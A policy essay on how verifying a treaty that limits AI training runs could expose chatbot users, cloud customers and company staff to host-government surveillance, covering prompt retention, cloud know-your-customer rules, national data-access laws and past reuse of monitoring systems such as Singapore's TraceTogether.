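Suppose a treaty bans large training runs but lets companies operate existing chatbots. An operator with 20,000 busy chips must show that the chips were running a chatbot for customers and not training a new model. The best evidence is the customers' conversations, because a monitor can run the same prompts through the same model and see whether the answers match. The draft treaty from 2025 lists re-running declared work as one of its methods.

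According to Cankaya and colleagues, monitors would need to re-run only 3,200 randomly chosen conversations to have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand, however large the service was. But if monitors wait months to choose which records to check, the operator has to keep every record until then.

Storing users' prompts conflicts with promises some companies make to customers. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offer "zero data retention" to customers who choose it. A law firm or clinic might use a service only on that condition. Storing prompts might also break data protection laws. Companies often have their own reasons to keep training data, such as finding errors, but Baker and colleagues think these reasons may apply less to users' prompts.

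A monitor could instead pose as an ordinary customer and check the answers to its own questions. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes such an audit, meant to show whether a company is running the model it claims to run. The monitor would not need to see other users' prompts, but it also would not learn what the rest of the company's chips were doing. The company keeps a technical log of about one kilobyte per token and can delete it after a set time if nobody asks for an audit. The log can include expert choices, which record which parts of the model processed each token. Nuriyev and Kulp used this kind of data to recover text.

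### Five ways to store less, tested against a hostile host

Baker and colleagues suggest five ways to reduce the risk of storing prompts, and say a treaty could combine them. They were mainly concerned with leaks from the company that holds the data. Confidential computing or trusted clusters would address the separate problem of letting a Verifier analyze the data without reading it. It is harder to protect the prompts from a host government, which may be able to demand them by law.

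**Exempting small users** would protect most individuals well, because there would be no records of their conversations for the host to seize. Small users would only confirm to the Verifier that their use was legitimate. Monitors would also check the identities of a sample of small users, to stop a large customer from posing as thousands of small ones, so a few names might be kept on file instead of many conversations. The exemption would make verification less precise, since small users might not notice if a company answered them with a smaller model than it claimed and used the spare chips for something else.

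**Letting customers store their own data** would spread the records over many places. Baker and colleagues think this would suit larger organizations. Police who wanted a newspaper's prompts would have to approach the newspaper, which would then know about the search and could go to court or warn its sources. A customer in another country could keep its records out of the host government's reach. But a human rights group inside the host country would have to keep a log that it might prefer to destroy, and its office could be easier to raid than a large cloud company.

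**Keeping data for only a few days** would limit what a later government inherited. It would help much less against an already hostile government, because officials with regular access could copy the records before the operator deleted them. Baker and colleagues would allow this short period especially when checks find no discrepancies, so a host that could falsely report a discrepancy might be able to have the records kept longer.

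**Secure local storage** is the weakest protection against the host. Baker and colleagues suggest storing encrypted data in a guarded building, keeping it in the data owner's country, or both. This would make it harder for foreign intelligence services and thieves to get the data. A dissident who lives in the host country would gain little, because her government could get access to the building, the operator's staff and probably the encryption keys. The same rule could help an exile if it moved her records to the country where she now lives.

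**Storing a small random sample** is the most promising of the five. The Verifier would pick fingerprints at random without seeing the conversations, and the operator would keep only the matching records. The Verifier would have to pick soon after each conversation, so that the operator could delete the rest, but not so soon that the operator could change its work in response.

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day and the operator keeps a daily sample of 3,200. If someone has ten conversations a day, a year of samples would have about a one in nine chance of including any of them, so a government looking for a particular person would usually find nothing.

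That estimate assumes that monitors can re-run one conversation at a time. Chatbots often process many users' prompts in one batch, and in some models the other prompts can affect the answer, in which case monitors would have to re-run the whole batch. If each batch contained 100 conversations, the year's samples would include about 12 of that person's 3,650 conversations. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that gives the same answer whatever else is in the batch. A treaty could require operators to use such software, so that each check involved only one user.

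The sample would protect people only if the host government had no say in choosing it. An official who could pick the records, or tell the operator which customers to include, could turn a random check into a search for particular people.

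## What customer registries, inspections and staff interviews reveal about named people

An official usually needs a second record to find out whose work sensor readings describe, but a customer registry lists names directly. Inspections and interviews add the names of the monitored companies' employees, and sometimes what they said about their employer. None of these methods requires new technology, so an early treaty would probably rely on them heavily.

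### From a proposal to a draft rule

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would have cloud providers check a large customer's legal identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose. According to Ansari, providers already collect the technical information the proposal would require, including chip-hours, chip types and how the chips are networked, because they use it for billing and fraud detection. The proposal would mainly add verified information about people.

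The US Commerce Department drafted a much broader version in January 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text. US companies that rent out servers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, including people on free trials. For each one, the provider would have recorded:

- name, email address and telephone number;
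- home or business address, and the places from which the customer would use the service;
- card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet;
- the internet address, date and time of each login.

The provider would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a customer or had substantial control over it, and to keep the file for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. Americans would have been exempt, but the provider would have had to collect enough information from every applicant to determine who was American.

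One stated aim of the draft was "to facilitate law enforcement requests for such records", so police use would have been part of the files' original purpose. A provider could also have sought an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved program against abuse of its servers. In deciding whether to grant it, the department would have considered how willingly the provider helped police investigations. A repressive government that copied that clause would be rewarding companies for volunteering information about their customers.

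The draft left most of the files with the providers. The department would have received descriptions of each provider's checks and some totals, such as the number of customers. Providers would have routinely sent names to the government only when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The provider would then have had 15 days to report the customer's identity, payment details and logins, along with the size and dates of the training run.

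AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports. But the identity checks rest on an older order, 13984, issued in January 2021 (official notice, republished by Justia, 2024). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, that order called for proposed "know your customer" rules for cloud providers. The government may therefore be able to revive the identity checks without a new order.

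### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The current identity checks come from export controls. For years, the US Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat renting computing power to a foreigner as an export. It took that position in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The bureau narrowed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center needs a US licence if they know the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Faisal reports that data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

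Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.

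The rule requires data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries, though it does not create a central registry. If the limit applies to all such customers together, as Morrison Foerster's summary suggests, an operator can't tell whether it has crossed the limit without asking its other customers who owns them. A start-up in Singapore with a Chinese investor might have to disclose the investor's stake even if it rents only a few chips. The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts, but an operator has to find out what a customer is doing to use that exemption.

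| Scheme | Who must be identified | Size limit | Who holds the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Large customers, their owners and key staff | Set in chip-hours | Cloud provider |
| 2024 draft, identity checks | All foreign customers and their main owners | None | Cloud provider |
| 2024 draft, training reports | Foreign customers training certain large models | To be set later | Provider and Commerce Department |
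| 2026 remote access rule | Customers with possible links to the listed countries | About 750 H100s | Data center operator, and probably the Commerce Department if the operator applies for a licence |

Rules like these can create customer records in countries whose governments had no part in writing the rules. A US rule from January 2026, published in the Federal Register, lets companies export chips such as the H200 to China if, among other conditions, the buyer runs "rigorous" identity checks to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company that meets this condition will hold, on Chinese territory, a verified list of its customers because of a US requirement. The 2024 draft would have had a similar effect wherever a foreign company resold American cloud services, since resellers would have had to keep the same records as the original provider.

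Nvidia is spreading the practice further. It plans to apply the remote access rules to servers containing its chips worldwide, Martin reports.

### How much computing would put a name on the list

A registry meant to catch the largest training runs could leave out almost everyone, because those runs are so expensive. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 93 million chip-hours on H100s and costs about $520 million at the 2024 price that Sastry and colleagues used. Rental prices vary by provider and contract. At $2 per chip-hour, the same run costs about $185 million, and at $1.08 it would cost $100 million.

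The table compares that run with four smaller ones. The newsroom and the university are invented examples, and $2 is an illustrative lower price.

| Use | Chip-hours | Operations | Cost at $5.60 an hour | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom: 8 chips for 30 days | 5,760 | 6 × 10^21 | $32,000 | $12,000 |
| Run a thousandth the size of the largest: 43 chips for 90 days | 93,000 | 10^23 | $520,000 | $185,000 |
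| Customer at the 2026 rule's limit: 750 chips for 90 days | 1.6 million | 1.7 × 10^24 | $9.1 million | $3.2 million |
| University: 200 chips for a year | 1.8 million | 1.9 × 10^24 | $9.8 million | $3.5 million |
| Largest run: 43,000 chips for 90 days | 93 million | 10^26 | $520 million | $185 million |

The newsroom would need to do about 16,000 times as much computing to reach 10^26 operations, so enforcing a treaty with that limit wouldn't require knowing the newsroom's name. If the limit were a thousand times lower, a run costing a few hundred thousand dollars would reach it, and many start-ups and university departments, and some of the larger human rights organizations, could afford one.

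The university might set off a warning well before that. Its total comes from hundreds of researchers doing unrelated work, but on a meter that counts only chip-hours, this looks the same as one long training run. If the threshold were 10^25 operations and the first of Egan and Heim's warnings came at a tenth of that, the university would set off a warning every year without training any model close to the limit. As better algorithms push thresholds down, more organizations would set off warnings in the same way.

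### Customers who rent through someone else

Many small organizations never sign a contract with a large cloud provider, so whether their names appear in a registry depends on who the rules treat as the customer.

The 2024 draft defined the customer as whoever contracted for the service, and it covered only services that let customers run software of their own choosing. Someone who typed questions into a chatbot was therefore outside the rule. Customer records would have named a university with one contract but not its students. A charity has no owners, but the records might have named its director as the person with substantial control. An exiled journalist renting a server for himself would have had to give a home or business address and the location where he would use the server.

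Unfortunately, users could have ended up on the list because they took more care with their documents. A newsroom that doesn't want an AI company to see its documents may rent a server and run a freely available model there. The draft would have counted that newsroom as a customer, while one that pasted the same documents into a commercial chatbot would have stayed off the list.

Intermediaries create another problem. Suppose a reseller rents 5,000 chips and divides them among 300 customers, none of which uses more than 50. Only the reseller is large, but a monitor can't rule out a hidden training run without knowing something about how the reseller divides the chips. The easy solution is to ask for its customer list, as Nvidia reportedly does with the smaller cloud companies it supplies. The reseller could instead report each customer's chip-hours, identifying customers by number, not name.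 The treaty body would then ask about a customer only if its total was suspiciously high or an inspection showed that several supposed customers were working together.

### What a registry could do without

A registry needs to show whether a customer could have broken the limit and whether several small customers are really one large one. Much of the information the 2024 draft would have collected does not help establish either.

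| Information | Use in checking compliance | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Show whether a customer could have crossed the limit | Send to the treaty body without a name |
| Legal identity and main owners | Link accounts held with different providers or through shell companies | Send a coded version; leave the names with the provider |
| Payment account | May expose shell companies paid from one source | Send a coded version or leave with the provider |
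| Stated purpose | Helps explain very large use | Ask only above a high threshold, and record a broad category |
| Key staff | Give the monitor someone to question | Omit; let the provider pass on questions |
| Address, email and telephone number | Help with the first identity check | Leave with the provider |
| Login times and internet addresses | Help show who controls an account | Omit for customers far below the limit |

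Small customers would not need to state a purpose. A customer that has used 5,760 chip-hours can't have carried out a training run that takes 93 million, whatever the work was for. Larger customers could certify that they were not training a prohibited model. In i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the cloud industry asked the Commerce Department to let providers rely on such certificates for their training reports. A dishonest customer would sign a false certificate, but its chip-hour count would limit the size of the run it could hide. The provider would not have to examine what its customers were running.

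An ordinary hash, the kind of short fingerprint proposed for data center traffic, would protect the coded names badly. A host government that got hold of the registry could compute the hash of every organization it disliked and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation would prevent this, provided the host couldn't get the key from a provider on its territory. Cryptographers have methods for keeping the key from providers. The provider scrambles the name, the treaty body applies its key to the scrambled version, and the provider unscrambles the result, so the provider never learns the key and the treaty body never sees the name. The treaty body could still add up the chip-hours of a coded owner that appeared at several providers.

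Determined cheats could still use owners with no visible connection to one another, but a list of plain names would not prevent that either. The protection for customers is also limited, because each provider would still know who they were and the host could ask the providers one by one. That would take longer than searching a single national file, and a company's lawyers could object to each request.

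### People inside the monitored companies

A treaty body that sends inspectors into a data center will need to know whom they met and which rooms they entered. The company's entry system will probably record the visit too. If an inspector asks an engineer about a locked room and the treaty body demands access to it the next day, the engineer's managers can guess what she said without seeing any notes.

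The host government also has strong reasons to want to know. If it is secretly breaking the treaty, an honest employee could expose it. If only the company is cheating, the host may want to find out before the treaty body does, because failing to report the violation could make it look complicit. Even a compliant government may suspect employees who talk to foreign inspectors of passing on trade secrets. Baker and colleagues include protecting whistleblowers from their own state among the problems they analyze.

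Refusing an interview may also be risky. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a lack of cooperation as a violation in itself. Such a rule would give the host government a legitimate reason to make employees available for interviews, and perhaps to ask them afterwards how the interviews went. An employee who declines might attract the attention of both the government and the inspectors.

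The best way to hide a whistleblower is probably to bring in everyone with relevant knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest a supervised room where neither side can see the employee's screen, so that someone reporting a violation looks the same as someone with nothing to report. For this to work, everyone should come on a fixed schedule and stay for the same length of time. If all 1,254 people credited on Google's Gemini spent 20 minutes in the room twice a year, the visits would take 836 hours, only about half of one supervisor's working year.

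But the room is likely to be on the host's territory, where a hidden camera or altered keyboard would defeat the arrangement. The treaty body would need to supply the computer and check the room before each session. It would also have to be careful how it used the answers. If only five people knew about a secret training run, the host could narrow its search for the informant to those five as soon as inspectors asked about the run. Frequent random inspections would help, because an inspection that followed a tip would look like all the others.

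Face-to-face interviews are harder to disguise. Asking everyone the same short list of agreed questions would keep the notes brief and make employees less likely to reveal something about a colleague. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries, whom the monitored side may trust more easily than citizens of a rival. Using them as interviewers might also protect employees, since a host would find it harder to portray a routine conversation with, say, a Swiss interviewer as contact with an enemy.

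Baker and colleagues decline to recommend research on lie detectors. This gives up a real chance to improve interviews, whose value depends on how well guilty employees can lie. The decision still seems right, because police could use a reliable lie detector to question any prisoner about who else attended a meeting, whereas a power sensor is of little use outside a data center.

Technical inspections raise a related problem because human inspectors remember what they see. Baker and colleagues would limit how much information inspectors receive during a test, and mention physically isolating volunteers who see more. They also consider AI inspectors, whose memory the two sides could erase afterwards. Nobody could then bribe or threaten the AI into naming the people whose files it had read, but Baker and colleagues were unsure in 2025 when AI would be reliable enough to do inspections.

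### Six resident inspectors at Anthropic

A voluntary version of long-term inspection already exists. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

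The arrangement suggests that a leading AI company can tolerate outsiders who stay for long periods and publish criticism. It is weaker evidence about a treaty, because Anthropic chose to let METR in and no government is using the six people to check on a rival. Resident inspectors would also come to know the staff well. They could notice a change of mood or a missing colleague that a visitor with a checklist would overlook, and employees might trust them enough to speak openly. This knowledge of the staff would make the inspectors valuable to a host government, which would know which six people to follow or question.

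Redaction would be more dangerous under a treaty. A company has to read a report to check it for trade secrets, and a host government would probably demand the same right to check for military secrets. If the draft quoted employees, the government would learn what they had said even if it removed nothing. Inspectors could avoid this by keeping testimony in a separate file and giving the government only the technical findings to review.

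## Which laws let a host government demand the data

Companies usually hold customer names and activity logs, so a host government seldom needs to break into anything to get them. Officials identify who has the record and use a law that requires the holder to hand it over. Secrecy rules determine whether the customer finds out, and courts decide whether anyone can refuse. If the national authority already has the record, officials may only need to request it internally.

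A cloud provider that rents eight chips to a newsroom for a month knows the newsroom's name, how it pays and when its staff log in. A treaty might also require the provider to record the newsroom's verified owners. China, Russia, the United States and Britain all have laws that would let officials obtain much of this information.

### Two readings of China's intelligence law

Two articles of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) are central to the argument about Chinese companies. Article 7 obliges every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require that help. Both articles remain in the law, which legislators last revised in April 2018, according to China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)*.

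On the common reading of China's National Intelligence Law, a Chinese company must hand over anything the intelligence agencies want. Within weeks of the law's adoption, Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called its obligations ill-defined and open-ended. In 2020, the US Department of Homeland Security warned that Chinese companies running data centers, at home or abroad, may have to share data secretly even where local law forbids it. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, cites that warning and says China has the world's "least constrained system for state access" to data.

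Jeremy Daum of the website China Law Translate reads Article 7 more narrowly. He doubts that its drafters meant to make companies gather or share information. He notes that the law punishes people who obstruct intelligence work but has no separate penalty for failing to help. The words "in accordance with law" may also bring in limits from other statutes, such as the one protecting personal information. Article 11, which describes what the agencies should collect, concerns national security threats that involve foreigners.

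The law's text partly supports Daum. Articles 8 and 19 require the agencies to respect people's rights and stay within their powers, and Article 27 lets anyone file a complaint. Obstruction carries up to 15 days' detention unless it amounts to a crime. But the law doesn't specify whether a flat refusal counts as obstruction, and Daum accepts that a company could hardly resist a direct request. Cory thinks the exact limits of the duty matter little, because no independent court can enforce them and nobody has to disclose when the state obtains data.

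The narrower reading would do little to protect treaty data. Article 11's focus on foreigners might rule out many domestic matters, but employees who talk to foreign inspectors could easily fall within it. Officials also wouldn't have to ask anyone to spy, because Article 16 lets intelligence officers with approval and identification enter restricted places, question people and examine or take files. Article 17 lets them requisition buildings and communications equipment and, if necessary, install their own equipment. Neither article exempts a data center that contains treaty sensors.

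### Chinese rules on records that already exist

Two other Chinese laws make the dispute over Article 7 less important. Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, police and state security agencies can obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes, and whoever holds the data must cooperate. The agencies must follow strict approval procedures, but the approval comes from within the government, not from a court.

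China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026. Article 30 requires network operators to give police and state security agencies technical support and assistance, according to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The law's definition of an operator includes anyone who owns or manages a network, so it would cover most data centers.

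The same law also requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, so they have records to hand over. Operators that provide internet access or messaging must check users' real identities. Baker and colleagues suggested deleting treaty data after a few days, but in China traces of the same activity could survive in the required logs.

Article 32 looks more promising because information that cyberspace regulators obtain through their cybersecurity work "shall not be used for any other purposes". A treaty would need this kind of limit, but Article 32 binds only the departments doing that work. Officials responsible for a breach face disciplinary action under Article 74. Neither article gives the newsroom a way to get its records back from the police.

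### Russia's direct connection

Russian officials often don't need to ask a company for data, because telecom companies must connect their networks directly to the FSB's SORM system. FSB officers generally need a court's permission to intercept someone's messages, but they don't have to show it to the company. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found this arrangement particularly prone to abuse. The European Court can no longer hear complaints about anything Russia has done since September 2022.

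Russian retention rules also make older data available. Since 2018, telecom companies have had to keep the content of calls and messages for up to six months, and records of who contacted whom for three years. Messaging services must also give the FSB whatever it needs to decode encrypted messages. A localization law in force since 2015 requires companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases inside Russia. Authorities blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for failing to comply.

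Companies that rent out servers came under similar rules in December 2023. They must register with the state, identify their customers and meet the security services' technical requirements for surveillance. The provider would therefore have the newsroom's verified name even without a treaty, and the FSB might be able to read the newsroom's unencrypted traffic without telling the provider.

### Section 702 and ordinary subpoenas in the United States

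Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American communications and cloud companies hand over the messages of foreigners outside the country. A special court approves the rules once a year but doesn't approve each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

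Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it continues because existing orders stay in force until they run out (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the section before the new Congress takes office (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups oppose renewal without major reforms. As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to include renewal in the annual defense bill. Without renewal, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

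An American newsroom can't be a Section 702 target, but the agencies could collect its messages to a source abroad who is a target. The FBI can then search the collected data for Americans without a warrant. By its own count, it made 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. The main reform before Congress would require a warrant for these searches, but it covers only Americans' data, so it would not help a foreign newsroom that rents chips in Virginia.

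Ordinary criminal law is a more likely route to a customer file. Under the Stored Communications Act, investigators generally need a warrant to read what a customer has stored. A subpoena is enough to get the customer's name, address, payment details, login times and internet addresses, and many subpoenas need no judge's approval. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have made cloud companies collect nearly the same information from foreign customers. A judge can forbid the company to tell the customer about the demand, though the company can challenge that order in court.

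The CLOUD Act of 2018 extends such orders to data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls anywhere in the world. If an American company ran a data center in Malaysia, the US and Malaysian governments could both demand the newsroom's file. The act also allows agreements under which foreign governments send orders directly to US companies, and Britain and Australia have signed such agreements. Cory complains that foreign critics dwell on the CLOUD Act because American procedures are visible and open to challenge, and pay little attention to what Chinese providers must do. That's a fair point about the two systems as a whole, but a customer whose provider is under a gag order may know no more about the search than a customer in China would.

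### Britain's secret order to Apple

In January 2025, the British government ordered Apple to make the encrypted backups of users anywhere in the world readable, The Washington Post reported the following month. It used a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act. Such a notice obliges a company to keep its systems accessible so that later warrants will work, but doesn't itself require the company to hand over data. A minister issues the notice and a judicial commissioner approves it. The company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

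Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from Britain and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the basic details of the case secret. In August, the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October, the Financial Times reported a new order limited to British users.

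A power of this kind would threaten treaty monitoring more than a request for records would, because a government could use it to order the redesign of a protected system. Under the British act, however, a notice can require a company to remove encryption only if the company applied it or had someone apply it on its behalf. If the treaty body encrypted its own sensor readings and kept the keys abroad, a notice probably could not require the data center's operator to remove that encryption.

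### The same demand to three holders

The newsroom's records could be with a domestic cloud company, a foreign company's local subsidiary, or a local contractor that looks after the treaty body's equipment. The table assumes that the treaty gives none of them special protection.

| Host | Domestic cloud company | Foreign company's subsidiary | Treaty body's contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Must give security agencies existing records; no independent court to stop them | Same duties; agencies can also approach Chinese employees | Same duties; officers can enter the site and install equipment |
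| Russia | Must identify customers and accommodate interception | Same duties, unless the parent leaves the market | The FSB can intercept its traffic through a telecom company |
| United States | Subpoena for customer details, warrant for content; can go to court | Same; may also argue that foreign law forbids disclosure | Subpoena or warrant; perhaps Section 702 for foreign targets |
| Britain | Warrants and secret notices; can seek review | Same; notices can also reach the parent abroad | Same, if it controls part of a communications network |

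A foreign parent company offers limited protection against these demands. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese employees of American companies to assist intelligence agencies. The head office might never find out. Cory reports that regulators penalized Dior in September 2025 after its Chinese business sent personal information to the French parent without approval. A subsidiary may therefore find it easier to give data to the host government than to its own head office.

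The contractor is probably in the weakest position to resist a demand for data. Apple had the resources to give up a feature and fight in court, while a small maintenance company might have only one important client and all its staff living in the host country. In the United States, Congress widened Section 702 in 2024 to cover most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. That could include a company that services network taps, although a Senate bill would narrow the definition again.

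In some countries, a suitable contractor may also be hard to separate from the state. Just Security notes that members of the US Congress have scrutinized G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, over its apparent ties to surveillance and spyware companies.

Companies can't hand over data they don't have. When an American grand jury subpoenaed the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal provided only the dates an account was created and last connected. A contractor that looked after sealed equipment without holding the keys could comply fully with a demand and reveal nothing about the newsroom. Lacking the keys would not help if officials made the contractor install something new.

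### How a transfer ban could leave the host with the only full copy

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law could block a treaty body from getting a Chinese data center's activity log after the center reports a suspicious month. The article forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without government approval. According to an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, cited by Cory, the ban covers all data, however harmless, and the law doesn't explain how to get approval.

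The operator could argue that a treaty body is neither a court nor a police force. If it shared data with the treaty body on that basis and was wrong, it could face a fine of up to 5 million yuan, about $735,000, and lose its business licence. Under Article 35, a company that refuses to give data to China's own police faces a maximum fine of 500,000 yuan, a tenth as much. A cautious operator would therefore refuse the treaty body and cooperate with the police.

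Other rules could also block the transfer. Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" in China and to undergo a security assessment before sending it abroad. Regulators might classify a large AI data center as critical, and the definition of important data is vague enough for them to apply it after the fact. According to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025), Chinese secrecy rules have also added a category of "work secrets" for information that falls short of a state secret but could do harm if leaked.

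While the request waits for approval, the log stays on the operator's disks, where police and security agencies can demand it. The treaty body might receive a summary that officials had edited, or nothing at all. It could not then check for cheating, while the host would have the full record of what the newsroom and every other customer had done. The result would be the same even if officials had blocked the transfer only because they feared foreign spying.

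Democracies restrict transfers too. Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation makes a foreign court or agency's order for personal data enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and four other countries. The rule could stop a treaty body from sharing such data with inspectors based in Beijing. But both rules accommodate international agreements, so a well-drafted treaty could avoid conflicting with them.

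### What a treaty would have to override

Lifting the transfer bans would let the treaty body do its job but wouldn't stop the host from reading the copy that stays in the country. A treaty and the national laws implementing it would have to deal with several kinds of domestic rules.

| Rule | Examples | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to hand over data | China's intelligence and data security laws; US subpoenas; British warrants | Exempt treaty records, except when investigating a treaty violation |
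| Duty to provide technical access | Russia's SORM; British capability notices | Exempt treaty equipment |
| Transfer ban | China's Articles 36 and 39; Russia's localization law | Approve the agreed reports in advance |
| Minimum retention period | China's six-month logs; Russia's three-year records | Let operators delete treaty data on schedule |
| Secrecy order | US gag orders; British notices | Let the holder tell the treaty body about any demand |

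China could lift its transfer bans fairly easily. Under Article 36, officials must handle foreign requests according to China's treaties, and Article 39 does not apply where another law or regulation provides otherwise. China could also follow the model of its free trade zones, where companies can send data abroad without the usual restrictions unless the data is on a published "negative list". The intelligence law would be harder to change because it has no exception for treaties. The legislature would have to add one, and security agencies would probably object to foreign-run equipment they could not inspect.

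Exemptions elsewhere could be temporary. When a US treaty and a US statute conflict, American courts generally apply the later one, so a future Congress could restore the government's access. In Britain, a treaty changes domestic law only if Parliament legislates, and a later Parliament can repeal that legislation. Since 2020, Russia's constitution has allowed the country to ignore international bodies' decisions if it considers them unconstitutional.

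Even a lasting exemption would protect only the treaty's own records. The treaty body might claim immunity for its archives, but that immunity would not automatically cover a cloud company's billing files. Police could still get the newsroom's name and login times from those files with an ordinary subpoena. Democracies would probably insist on keeping this power, since a rule that kept police from getting billing files would also protect fraudsters who rent servers.

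A more realistic law would let police use their normal sources but bar them from using the verified ownership records, sensor readings and stored prompts collected for the treaty. It could also make anything taken from treaty records inadmissible in court. That would discourage prosecutors in countries with independent judges, but it would affect intelligence agencies much less, because they often want information they never intend to use at trial.

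## Whether governments have reused monitoring systems built for another purpose

A law that keeps police from accessing treaty records is useful only if it stays in force when those records could help solve a serious crime. Governments have promised similar limits on official use before, for Singapore's contact-tracing app, Germany's truck tolls and INTERPOL's notices, and some of those limits held much better than others. In Greece and the United States, intruders broke into the systems phone companies use for lawful wiretaps.

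These five cases can show how a limit on a monitoring system's use fails or holds, but not how often, because they were chosen to include both outcomes. Even a much longer list of well-known cases would be a poor guide to how likely reuse is under an AI treaty. It would omit secret reuse that nobody exposed, and systems used only for their original purpose attract little attention.

### Singapore's contact-tracing app

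Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been close to someone with COVID-19. Phones and small tokens exchanged Bluetooth signals and kept a list of close contacts. According to *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (Balakrishnan, 2021), written by the minister in charge, the list stayed encrypted on the user's device, contained no GPS locations and was deleted after 25 days. By the time of the clarification, 78 percent of residents had joined.

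In a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), an opposition member recalled that several Singaporean ministers had given blanket assurances since at least mid-2020 that TraceTogether data would be used only for contact tracing. On January 4, 2021, Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, told parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The power came from the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets police order anyone to produce data. Balakrishnan, one of the ministers who had given an assurance, admitted the next day that he "had not thought of" the code when he did so.

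The app's technical protections kept officials from following everyone's movements, as intended, but police could still order a particular person to hand over a phone or token.

Within a month, the government brought an urgent bill to parliament. According to *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, the bill limited police use of the data to investigating seven categories of serious offence, including murder, kidnapping and terrorism, regardless of what any other law allowed. Officials who misused the data could face two years in prison or a fine of up to S$20,000, four times the previous maximum. The bill also required agencies to delete personal data once the pandemic ended.

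Some members of Singapore's parliament wanted to give police more access to contact-tracing data, for example in molestation cases. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, agreed that the data would be useful in such cases but refused to widen access. He also defended Singapore's choice against comparisons with Australia, which had barred its police from using contact-tracing data to investigate ordinary crimes.

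Tan said police had asked for TraceTogether data only once, after a murder in May 2020, and got nothing useful because the suspect didn't have the app. *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, announced that the government had deleted all the personal data except some relating to a murder in May 2020, which police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction. If this was the same murder, the data police kept may have come from other people's devices or turned out to be useless, but neither statement explains the discrepancy.

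The scandal had no visible effect on participation, which had passed 80 percent by February 2021. But that figure counted everyone who had ever downloaded the app or collected a token, so it wouldn't show how many people had stopped using them.

### Germany's truck tolls

Germany's limit on reusing truck toll records has held for two decades, although a court found a way around it before the toll system started. Trucks carry a device that helps identify the toll roads they have used, and cameras over the road photograph vehicles to catch drivers who haven't paid. Together, these records could reveal a driver's movements.

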